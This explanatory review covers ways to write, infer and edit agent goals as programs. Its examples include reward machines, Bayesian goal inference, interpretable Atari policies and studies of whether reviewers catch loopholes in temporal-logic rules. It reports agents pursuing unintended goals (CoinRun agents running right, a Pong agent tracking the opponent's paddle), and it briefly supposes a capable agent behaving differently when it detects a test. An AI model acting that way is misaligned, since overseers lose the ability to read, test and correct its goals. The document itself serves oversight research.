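Shields and guardrails restrict what an agent does, but its goal stays in the network's weights. Researchers have also tried to express goals as small programs. A designer can write the program and use it to train or direct the agent, or an observer can infer which program best explains the agent's behaviour. Either way, the overseer gets a goal to read, but the agent may be pursuing a different one.

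### A two-step objective

Training code usually treats the reward as a black box that returns a number after each step. But somebody had to program that box, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out, so its structure can be put on show. Their reward machine, which they first proposed in 2018, is always in one of a few states. Events move it from state to state, and each move pays a reward. In their main example, a robot on a grid has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on the decorations:

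| State of the machine | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. A robot that visits the office first and then gets coffee earns nothing until it goes back to the office. A reward based only on the robot's position could not distinguish the two office visits, because the robot stands on the same square both times.

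At each step the machine updates its state $u$ by

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t,\; L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the table of moves, and the labelling function $L$ returns the events that have just happened. The policy becomes $\pi(a|s,u)$, which depends on both the robot's position and the machine's state.

An overseer can read the order of the steps and the definition of success straight from the table. The table also shows that the designers gave breaking a decoration the same reward, 0, as never delivering anything, so a robot with no clear route to the office has no incentive to avoid breaking decorations. An overseer who considers a broken vase worse than a missing coffee can change two of the zeros to −1 and retrain the robot. Some objectives don't fit in such a table, because a reward machine has finitely many states and can't keep a count that has no upper limit.

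The table also depends on the labelling function to detect events correctly. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, handle unreliable detectors by keeping a probability for each state of the machine. If the robot has coffee with probability 0.9 when it reaches the office, it receives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Their system also learns the machine from the unreliable event records, given correct information about whether each attempt succeeded. On the coffee task, it eventually did as well as an agent with a perfect handwritten machine. The reward still depends on the detectors, so a robot that could trigger the coffee detector without any coffee would be rewarded for reaching the office empty-handed.

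People's goals are often more elaborate than fetching coffee. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, and translated 98 of the games by hand into programs. In one, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. An interpreter modelled on reward machines computes the score from a recording of someone's play.

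This shows short programs can express varied goals, but the sample favoured goals that suit programs. The researchers required every game to have a scoring system, and left out eight games that were unclear or too complex. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. A general-purpose assistant's goal is probably more like doing well in school than like winning a block-throwing game.

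An objective written as code can still be hard to read. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) makes this criticism of Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them based on the results.

### Inferring a goal from actions

When nobody has written the goal down, an observer can ask how likely the agent's actions would be under each candidate goal, and combine this with how plausible each goal was beforehand:

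$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\; P(\text{goal})$$

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, apply this to a maze where an agent wants one of three gems and needs keys to open the doors. Suppose the three gems are equally plausible at first. The agent picks up a key that is most useful for reaching the yellow gem, and later turns back for a second key that only the blue gem requires. With made-up likelihoods, the calculation goes as follows:

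| Gem | Prior | Likelihood of taking the first key | Probability afterwards | Likelihood of turning back | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Blue | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Red | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The likelihoods must come from a model of how the agent plans. In a common model, the agent knows the best route to its goal but sometimes makes random mistakes. In one of the mazes, an observer using this model kept favouring yellow after the agent had turned back, because undoing a move looked like a random mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead, acts on a partial plan and then plans again. They write this model as a probabilistic program in Gen and run many copies with different goals, keeping those that match what the agent does. In the same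 maze, the observer using their model switched to blue.

The observer can also infer a goal from a failed attempt. In another maze, the agent used up its key on a door near the blue gem and could not go any further, but the observer still concluded that it wanted the blue gem. An overseer who judged the agent only by what it achieved would have learned nothing about its goal.

Three quarters of the way through the agents' actions, the observer ranked the true goal first in 74% of the gem mazes and in 87% of cases in a simulated computer intrusion with 20 possible goals. Its estimates correlated at 0.89 with those of eight people who watched the same mazes, compared with 0.51 for the random-slip model. But its accuracy depended on how it assumed the agents planned. In a task where agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents judged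 their distance from the goal more crudely than the observer assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attributed the drop partly to how randomly the agents behaved.

Their observer chose from a fixed list of goals. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) have a vision-language model propose goals as Python programs after watching one to three demonstrations. A motion planner then scores how sensible the demonstrated movements would be under each program. Suppose a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. The movement fits both "put the mug on the coaster" and the same instruction with "keep it upright" added. Few of the ways to carry out the shorter instruction keep the mug upright, so the longer one explains the movement better. The robot then runs the chosen program on new objects in a new layout. It succeeded more often than systems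 where a vision-language model planned without this kind of inference, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) leaves out goals. A language model writes programs that predict an agent's next action directly, and Bayes' rule weights them by how well they predict. This may suit an agent that acts from habit, but an overseer can't learn the agent's goals by reading such a program, only what it will do.

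### Learning rules by watching

Demonstrations can reveal constraints as well as destinations. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe a robot that must reach a charging tile without touching lava. A human operator wants to add a rule that a robot which has been in water must dry off before it recharges, and conveys this through five demonstrations. The software compares 930 candidate rules, and scores each by how much more often the demonstrations satisfy it than random movement would. If all $n$ demonstrations satisfy a rule, and random movement satisfies it with probability $p$, the score reduces to

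$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{n}$$

The method prefers rules that random movement is unlikely to satisfy. With five demonstrations, a rule that random movement satisfies half the time scores 32, while one it satisfies 90% of the time scores 1.7. The method found exactly the intended rule in 95 seconds. In a follow-up, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) identified tasks, represented as finite-state machines, from one or two demonstrations.

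The lava example also shows why a rule can be safer than an inferred numerical reward. The researchers used a standard method to infer a point value for each kind of tile from the demonstrations. An agent maximising those points avoided the lava, but when the researchers removed one charging tile, the path with the most points ran through it. The rule "never touch lava" doesn't depend on where the charging tiles are.

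Inferred rules can be wrong in ways that a reader would notice. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues recorded people setting a dinner table 71 times. The only required order was that the dinner plate, small plate and bowl be placed in that sequence when stacked. One version of the method recovered this rule. Another added that the fork must come before the spoon, because people had placed them that way in all but four demonstrations. The researchers had set the method so that one violation cancelled the support of about four conforming demonstrations, so four violations were too few to outweigh the other 67. Anyone who has set a table could spot the mistaken rule and delete it, which would be much harder if it were spread across a network's weights.

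False rules are more common when an observer has to separate norms from self-interest. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates agents that eat apples beside a river, where pollution slows the growth of new apples. A newcomer watches three experienced agents and weighs 68 possible norms, such as "don't take apples from another agent's territory". Passing up a nearby apple goes against an agent's self-interest, so it is evidence that a norm forbids taking that apple. When the experienced agents followed five norms, the newcomer had learned 83% of them after 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from punishment needed millions of steps.

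However, only 32% of the norms the newcomer had learned were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through, so watching for longer didn't fix the problem. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates, since the method updated its belief in each norm separately. Others described situations that never came up. For example, the newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty, and it concluded that agents must not move then. It also tended to miss the norm that farmers must pay cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to hand over the apples and often failed.

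### Whether the program describes the agent's goal

The demonstrators in these experiments were people or planning programs whose goals the researchers already knew. Overseeing a neural policy is harder because the policy may have learned something nobody intended.

Zandonati and colleagues note that the same actions can serve many different tasks. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, which learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, show how serious this can be. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predicted the same actions. Their likelihoods are equal and cancel out:

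$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid \text{actions})}{P(\text{right end} \mid \text{actions})} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right end})}$$

An observer who starts out 90% sure that the agent's goal is the coin will still be 90% sure after watching the agent finish a million training levels.

Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. Parac and colleagues speed up learning by adding bonuses for progress, of the form $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ measures how close the agent is to finishing. These bonuses don't change which policies are optimal, so someone watching a perfect agent couldn't tell whether it had been trained with them, and wouldn't need to know. The ambiguity between the two CoinRun goals matters because they lead to different behaviour as soon as the coin moves.

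Another problem is that a goal left off the list of candidates has a prior probability of zero, and it stays at zero whatever the agent does. Shah and colleagues ran into this when they tested an agent that had to visit three places in a fixed order and two others at any time. One of their priors allowed only a single fixed sequence of visits, which excluded the true rule. They knew the true rule, so they could tell that they needed other priors. An overseer who didn't know it would get probabilities that add up to 1 over a list of wrong goals. Language models can propose a much wider range of goals, but Zandonati and colleagues rely on what theirs has learned about the goals people plausibly have, and a network trained on a video game can end up with a goal that no person would have.

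Writing the objective as a program in advance doesn't avoid the difficulty if the program only supplies the reward. CoinRun's reward could be written as a reward machine with one row, "reach the coin: 10 points", but an overseer who relied on that row to judge what the agents were doing would have been wrong. Similarly, if the coffee machine stood next to a printer in every training office, the coffee robot might learn to go to printers. A trained Pong agent can also win while following the wrong cue. The policy receives the reward machine's state, which indicates the next step, but the network still determines how the agent acts on it.

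A written goal has more control over behaviour when a planner uses it directly. Zandonati and colleagues' robot searches for movements that satisfy the program, so editing the program changes what the robot tries to do without retraining. Mistakes can come from the program, perception or the planner's model of the world, but not from a mismatch between the program and a separately learned goal. This approach requires a planner that can handle the task, and many neural policies exist because no such planner was available.

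### Uncertainty and test situations

One precaution is to report the whole probability distribution instead of the single best program. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where a language model was shown one move in a block-stacking puzzle and gave every candidate goal the same likelihood. That result is little use as a prediction, but an overseer who sees it knows to keep watching. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot that is unsure what a person wants asks a question when the expected information is worth the interruption.

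These probabilities can be misleading. The newcomer in the apple simulation counted a norm as learned only when its probability reached 95%, and most of the norms that passed were false. A high threshold doesn't help much if the calculation leaves out the real explanation, such as a river that other agents keep clean.

Better evidence comes from situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions. Suppose an overseer is 90% confident that a CoinRun agent wants the coin, and moves the coin to the middle of the level. An agent that wants the coin might run past it by mistake 5% of the time, while one that wants the right-hand end might run past it 90% of the time. If the agent runs past the coin, the overseer's confidence that it wants the coin drops to 33%, and a second such run reduces it to 3%. Zandonati and colleagues apply the same principle to detours, which are evidence of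 an intended stop only if a more direct route would otherwise have been better. To find out whether a delivery robot avoids a corridor because of a rule, an overseer should therefore make that corridor the quickest route.

Someone has to think of the rival goal before designing such a test. A capable agent might also behave differently when it detects a test, which is one reason researchers audit neural models' internals for hidden objectives. Randomly varying the environment can expose some rival goals that nobody has listed. A written objective is useful here even if the policy never learned it, because software can score every run against it. An agent that runs past the coin scores zero on that level, so the overseer can tell that something is wrong without first guessing what goal the agent has learned.

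## Can people find and correct an agent's faults by editing its rules?

Pong provides the best-documented example both of an agent winning while following the wrong cue and of people finding such a fault by reading a policy. The researchers who found the fault also removed it, and similar repairs have followed in other games and in simulated household tasks. Some edits changed the agent's behaviour at once, while others required retraining. Nearly all the people who made these edits had built the systems themselves, and they worked in small environments where software supplied each object's position.

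### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, an agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained neural agents that usually won, using the screen images as input. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the ball and both paddles and showed no sign of a fault.

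The researchers also built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which choose each action in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions compute relations, such as the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball.
3. A decision tree tests these properties and relations to pick an action.

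For the third stage, they train a small neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it. A person can trace the tree's tests at any moment of play. In Pong, the trace showed that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This strategy works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996.

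To check the finding, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. The SCoBots and the ordinary neural agents both fell to about the level of random play, so reading one agent's tree had exposed a fault that was also present in agents nobody could read.

The repair was to delete the opponent's paddle from the list of objects and retrain the agent. Deleting the paddle also removed every relation involving it. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before the repair, and could also play when the opponent was hidden.

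The table gives average scores on all nine Atari games in the study. Higher scores are better. "Guidance" means the researchers removed objects, properties or relations they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Neural agent | SCoBots, no guidance | SCoBots, with guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
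| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Guided SCoBots beat the neural agent in seven games, though some of the gaps are small. The neural agents were not especially strong. The same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the games that doesn't randomly repeat the agent's last action. The results suggest that a policy can be readable without playing much worse in games like these, but they don't establish that readable policies play better.

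Guidance did not always help. In Boxing it lowered the score from 97.1 to 69.0, perhaps because the researchers had removed useful information, such as the boxers' previous positions. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for being close to the two flags it had to pass between, and it learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. Although the faulty reward was a readable one-line formula, the researchers had to watch the agent to discover the formula's effect.

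### Turning a network into an editable program

Policy distillation copies a trained policy into a simpler form. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents a distillation method called INTERPRETER. The neural network plays first, and the software fits a decision tree to its choices. The tree then plays, and the network labels each situation the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there. These labels matter because the tree's mistakes lead it into situations the network rarely visits. The software adds the new examples to the data, fits another tree, and keeps the best of ten trees.

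The trees can test the difference between two quantities, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's height. On the Atari games, trees that tested only one quantity at a time scored far below the networks. Finally, INTERPRETER translates the tree into ordinary Python.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the neural networks they were distilled from on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. Bigger trees may not fix these failures. Ringer and Tokic used the same distillation method with up to 1,024 leaves, but their Walker2d tree scored 1,815 against the network's 3,917, and their HalfCheetah tree scored 5,023 against 8,898.

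One of the Pong programs has six tests, and only one of them mentions the opponent:

```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25:
        return "LEFT"
    else:
        return "RIGHT"
```

When the ball is in roughly the opponent's half, this part of the program moves the paddle according to the opponent's height. (`LEFT` and `RIGHT` move it vertically.) Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. Without retraining, the edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and kept its score in a version where the opponent stops moving after each return.

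Their second edit was to a program for Seaquest, in which a submarine should rescue divers but earns its points mainly by shooting enemies. They added one line at the top:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of runs in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The line is short, but a reader needs to know what `diver_0` refers to, and the code doesn't make that clear. It presumably means a diver already on board, since the paper describes the fault as failing to bring collected divers to the surface. The line also overrides everything below it, including the rules for dodging sharks.

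Tennis took more work to repair because no single program matched the network. The researchers distilled one program for each side of the net and wrote a rule to switch between them. The combination did better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes, but the repair required two new distillations as well as an edit.

### Does auditing the copy audit the original?

A distilled program can match the original's actions without following the same rules. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's schedule for fertilising simulated maize, which gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program gave the same dose every time, but its tests compare the amount of nitrogen with the number of days since planting, the weight of the grain and the plants' biomass, while the schedule depends only on days. An agronomist found the program's main features sensible, but if a crop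 grew unusually slowly, the program's doses might well differ from the expert's.

Pong has the same ambiguity. The ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so a tree that tests the position of one will imitate a network almost as well as a tree that tests the other. If the tree tests `Enemy.y`, that is therefore only a reason to suspect that the network relies on the paddle's position.

The scores also show that copies behave differently from their teachers, and sometimes better. In a game about landing a spacecraft, one of Ringer and Tokic's trees scored 233, while the network it imitated scored 149.

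Editing the program changes the agent's behavior only if the program replaces the network. In that case, an audit of the program covers the agent's actual decisions. If the network keeps running, people can only use the program to decide what to test. Hiding the paddle was such a test, and it worked directly on the neural agents.

### Learned rules with weights

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduces NUDGE, which searches for logical rules that agree with a trained network, then trains those rules as the policy. Under a typical rule, the agent goes right if it has no key and the key is to its right.

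The search starts with very simple rules and adds one condition at a time. It scores each candidate rule $R$ over a set of recorded situations $s$:

$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \pi_\theta(s) \cdot \pi_R(s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the list of action probabilities from the network, and $\pi_R(s)$ is the list from a policy whose only rule is $R$. Their dot product is high when both lists favour the same action. The divisor $N$ grows with how often the rule's conditions hold, which stops vague rules from scoring highly just because they apply everywhere. NUDGE keeps the best candidates, gives them random weights, and adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning.

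These rules can be easy to edit. In one game, the agent controls a fish that should eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. Delfosse and colleagues changed the game so that colour decided which fish were dangerous, and replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" in the agent's rules. Without retraining, the edited agent scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for a neural agent and −0.64 for random play. The comparison shows that the edit worked, but it gives little evidence of how quickly a network could have adapted, because the neural agent had no way to learn about the change.

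The weights are harder to interpret. In a game about opening chests with matching keys, NUDGE scored 5.66. A version with the same rules but every weight set to 1 scored 0.51, slightly below random play at 0.57. Someone who read the rules without the weights would have a poor idea of what the agent does. NUDGE can delete low-weight rules after training, so there are fewer misleading rules to read.

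People also have to supply the predicates. For two Atari games, an expert provided the rules too. Fast reactions are especially difficult to write as rules, and in Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, a neural network handles those instead. BlendRL mixes two policies:

$$\pi(a|s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a|s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a|s)$$

The share $\beta$ changes from moment to moment and can be set by readable rules. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo, these rules give the network a larger share when a monkey or a falling coconut is close, and the logic a larger share when nothing is around. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training set their weights. The researchers deliberately didn't tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys, shoot enemies in Seaquest or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong, so the network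 had to learn those skills.

The mixture did much better than either approach alone. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100, the scores were:

| Game | Neural agent (PPO) | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26 | 112 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 15 | −4 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 28 | 2 | 48 |

But editing the logic can change an action's probability by at most $1-\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.8 when the agent is beside a monkey, deleting the only rule that recommends an action lowers that action's probability by no more than 0.2. The overseer could edit the mixing rules to give the logic more control there, but the logic has no rule for punching.

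As the Seaquest agent improved during training, more of its behaviour came from the neural network and less from rules that people could read, because it survived long enough to meet more enemies. Shindo and colleagues provide importance maps for the neural part, but such maps also looked reassuring for the faulty Pong agents.

### Testing each edit

An edit that takes effect without retraining leaves every other line unchanged, so an overseer can compare the old and new programs directly. Retraining may change the whole tree, so someone has to read it again. But retraining has an advantage in the Pong repair, because once the opponent's paddle is removed from the inputs, no part of the new policy can depend on it. Someone editing a long program by hand might miss one of the places that mention the paddle.

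Direct edits can also send an agent into situations that the rest of its program may handle poorly. The Seaquest program imitates a network that seldom brought divers to the surface, so its other rules may be less reliable when the agent does so. This is a good reason to rerun the agent after every change, even to a single line.

*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. A language model analyses failed runs and proposes changes to a set of explicit rules. In one example, an agent keeps trying to put an object into a closed cabinet, and the repair is a rule to open the cabinet first. The software accepts a change only if it improves results on the failing cases, or leaves those results unchanged while improving a measure chosen beforehand, such as the number of wasted steps. It also rejects any change that makes protected behaviours worse. After training, the rules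 determine the agent's actions and the language model is no longer used.

On simulated household tasks, the system began with no task rules and added 13 over three rounds. Each round took one family of tasks from no successes to complete success, without reducing success on the others, until the agent solved all 134 games. These edits filled gaps, which is easier than finding a wrong rule among many that work. Cao and colleagues also supplied the objects' states and the basic skills, such as picking things up.

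In the same study, instead of running the finished rules directly, the researchers also tried putting them into a language model's prompt and letting the model choose the actions. The model solved only 50% of the household games this way. An overseer who corrected a rule in that prompt could not count on the agent following it.

Edits that simplify a policy need testing too. Ringer and Tokic's most successful pruning method removes branches that the policy rarely uses, and cancels a cut if the reward falls too far. On a spacecraft-landing task, it reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average reward fell from 237 to 206. Some intermediate trees with more than 100 leaves scored below 140, so a tree's size doesn't reliably predict its performance. The method could also remove safety rules, because a branch for a rare emergency may hardly ever run in testing, and cutting it might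 barely change the average reward.

People can also directly edit policies that aren't written as explicit rules. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) corrects a robot that let go of objects too early. It uses six recorded mistakes to change the weights of the robot's network.

### Who made the edits

Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting co-wrote all five papers on SCoBots, INTERPRETER, NUDGE, BlendRL and Kintsugi, so most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. The discovery in Pong is the strongest evidence, because the researchers say nobody had known about the fault. INTERPRETER's Pong and Seaquest edits repaired problems that the SCoBots work had already described.

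The Atari experiments also avoided most of the difficulty of perceiving objects by reading their positions from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues made the detector miss 5% of objects and misplace the others by a few pixels, scores dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. However, they tested this with neural networks choosing the actions, not the readable trees. A list of objects also leaves out information needed in some games. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, Kohler and colleagues note that an extractor may treat the maze walls as background, so no rule can mention them.

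In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked people outside the research team to edit an agent's rules. Fifty participants, in five groups of ten, played a cooking game with an AI teammate. After each round, one group could view the teammate's decision tree and change its tests, its actions or their probabilities, while another group could only view the tree.

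In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, the editors improved over four rounds and scored higher than people who could only look at the tree. Among people who played with the same teammate but could not edit its tree, seeing the tree made no measurable difference. In a second kitchen, where the players had to pass ingredients across a barrier, editing did not help, and people with an unreadable neural teammate scored highest. The trees began at a disadvantage because they had scored well below the networks in simulated games. Participants who already knew about decision trees improved more in the first kitchen, so a typical overseer might need training.

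These participants were trying to raise a shared score, and after every round the game showed them whether their changes had helped. Someone looking for a fault like the one in Pong would have no such signal, because that agent was already winning.

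## Do people understand the rules they are shown?

An overseer usually has no game score to measure whether a change has helped, and has to judge the rules by reading them. Researchers have tested how well people understand rules by asking them to work out an agent's next action, rate how clear the rules seem, or decide whether the rules guarantee a good outcome. People are better at tracing a single action with trees and short lists of rules than with small neural networks. But an overseer most needs to notice when a rule set permits a bad outcome, and people often miss this.

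### Following a single decision

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart pole, a simulated task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The policies were a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of "if" tests, each leading straight to an action) and a small neural network. Participants traced each policy's decisions in five situations and predicted the agent's actions. They rated the tree and the list as more interpretable and usable than the network, and finished the task faster with them.

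The researchers simplified the network so that people could do its arithmetic by hand. Participants who later saw the full version consistently said they would have given up on the task, so the experiment probably understates how hard real networks are to trace. However, it measured ratings and completion times, which don't show that people predicted more accurately with the tree.

Cart pole is also an easy task for a readable policy. Converting the trained tree into plain yes-or-no tests lowered its score only from 500 to 499.5. In a spacecraft-landing task, the same conversion lowered the score from 97.9 to −88, so the readable version performed too poorly to be useful.

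### Ratings and other substitutes

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies from 0 to 10 for explainability, interpretability and trust. The policies were a set of polynomial equations, a long list of numerical rules from SCoBots, nine weighted logical rules from NUDGE, and a short Python program from INTERPRETER. The Python program scored highest on all three measures, and NUDGE came second. The ratings only compare kinds of symbolic policy, since none of the four was a neural network. The instructions told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully.

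Participants rated their trust in a policy by considering whether they could check that it chose the correct action for the correct reasons. The winning program contains a line that moves the paddle according to `Enemy.y`, the fault that the researchers later edited out. People may have trusted the program because they could see this line, or because they had missed it. The questionnaire had no question about what the agent was following, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

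Some of the same researchers later looked for measures that need no participants. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) rewrite every policy as plain Python that performs one simple operation after another. They then use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing that action, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Without the rewriting, policies of the same kind got almost the same score regardless of size.

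The two measures, speed and size in bytes, can rank policies differently. Trees were faster than neural networks because choosing an action uses only one path through the tree, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best balance of readability and reward came from a network in the spacecraft-landing task and from a tree in Pong.

These proxies are practical to apply to tens of thousands of policies, and their results agree with earlier user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations. But they measure the work of calculation rather than comprehension. Renaming `Enemy.y` to `x7` would make the Pong program slightly smaller and no slower, but would leave a reader little chance of finding the fault.

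### Judging a whole rule set

Tracing one action involves a single situation, whereas an overseer approving a rule set has to consider everything the rules allow. The best evidence on this task concerns temporal logic, a family of languages for rules about time. In signal temporal logic, $G_{[0,20]}$ means "at every step from 0 to 20", and $F_{[0,20]}$ means "at some step from 0 to 20". Suppose an agent has to fetch a flag and bring it home, and its rule is

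$$F_{[0,20]}(\text{at flag}) \;\land\; F_{[0,20]}(\text{at home})$$

This looks like a description of the task. But an agent that starts at home has already satisfied the condition about being home, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. To require a return journey, the designer has to put one condition inside the other:

$$F_{[0,20]}\big(\text{at flag} \;\land\; F_{[0,20]}(\text{at home})\big)$$

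Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people notice such gaps. Their 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw 30 cases from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of temporal-logic rules for the blue team. Blue had to reach a flag and return home without running into red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

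- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- The rules are invalid, because some plan obeys them and loses.

Participants had practised beforehand with feedback and earned money for each correct answer. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

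Participants did tend to approve the rules, so they were usually right when the rules were valid and usually wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, a reader of the flag rule above might imagine the agent fetching the flag and coming home, see that this plan obeys the rule, and never consider that an agent could also obey it by staying at the flag.

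This bias makes an overseer's approval less informative. Suppose half of the submitted rule sets are sound, and an overseer approves 70% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. An approved rule set would then have a 54% chance of being sound, only slightly above the 50% chance it had before review.

People were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help spot mistakes. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, but were very confident whether they were right or wrong. An organisation that hired such experts to review rules could not safely use their confidence to decide which reviews to check again.

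Some cases showed participants the raw formula, some an indented English translation and some a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did the length of the rules or how deeply they were nested, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex rules. The rules contained only 17 to 49 symbols, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would understand a rule set several pages long.

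Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic rules. Three of these cited social-science research in support, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Does practice help?

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to make people examine the rules more actively. In the study, 55 people judged whether rules for a simpler game were valid. In this game, a blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. One group only read the rules. The other groups also had to draw routes that obeyed the rules, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". In one of the drawing groups, software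 rejected any route that broke the rules.

Accuracy was 62% for people who only read, 66% for those who drew routes without feedback and 67% for those who drew them with feedback. The differences were not statistically significant, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also covered only one session, and educational research has found the strongest effects of such methods over a semester or more.

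The drawings show that people can understand what a rule requires and still misjudge the rule set. When the rules were invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. This makes sense because a faulty rule set may allow many winning routes as well as a losing one. One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught and ask whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

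Overall accuracy was 65%, which looks much better than the 45% in the first experiment. But the designs differed in several ways:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
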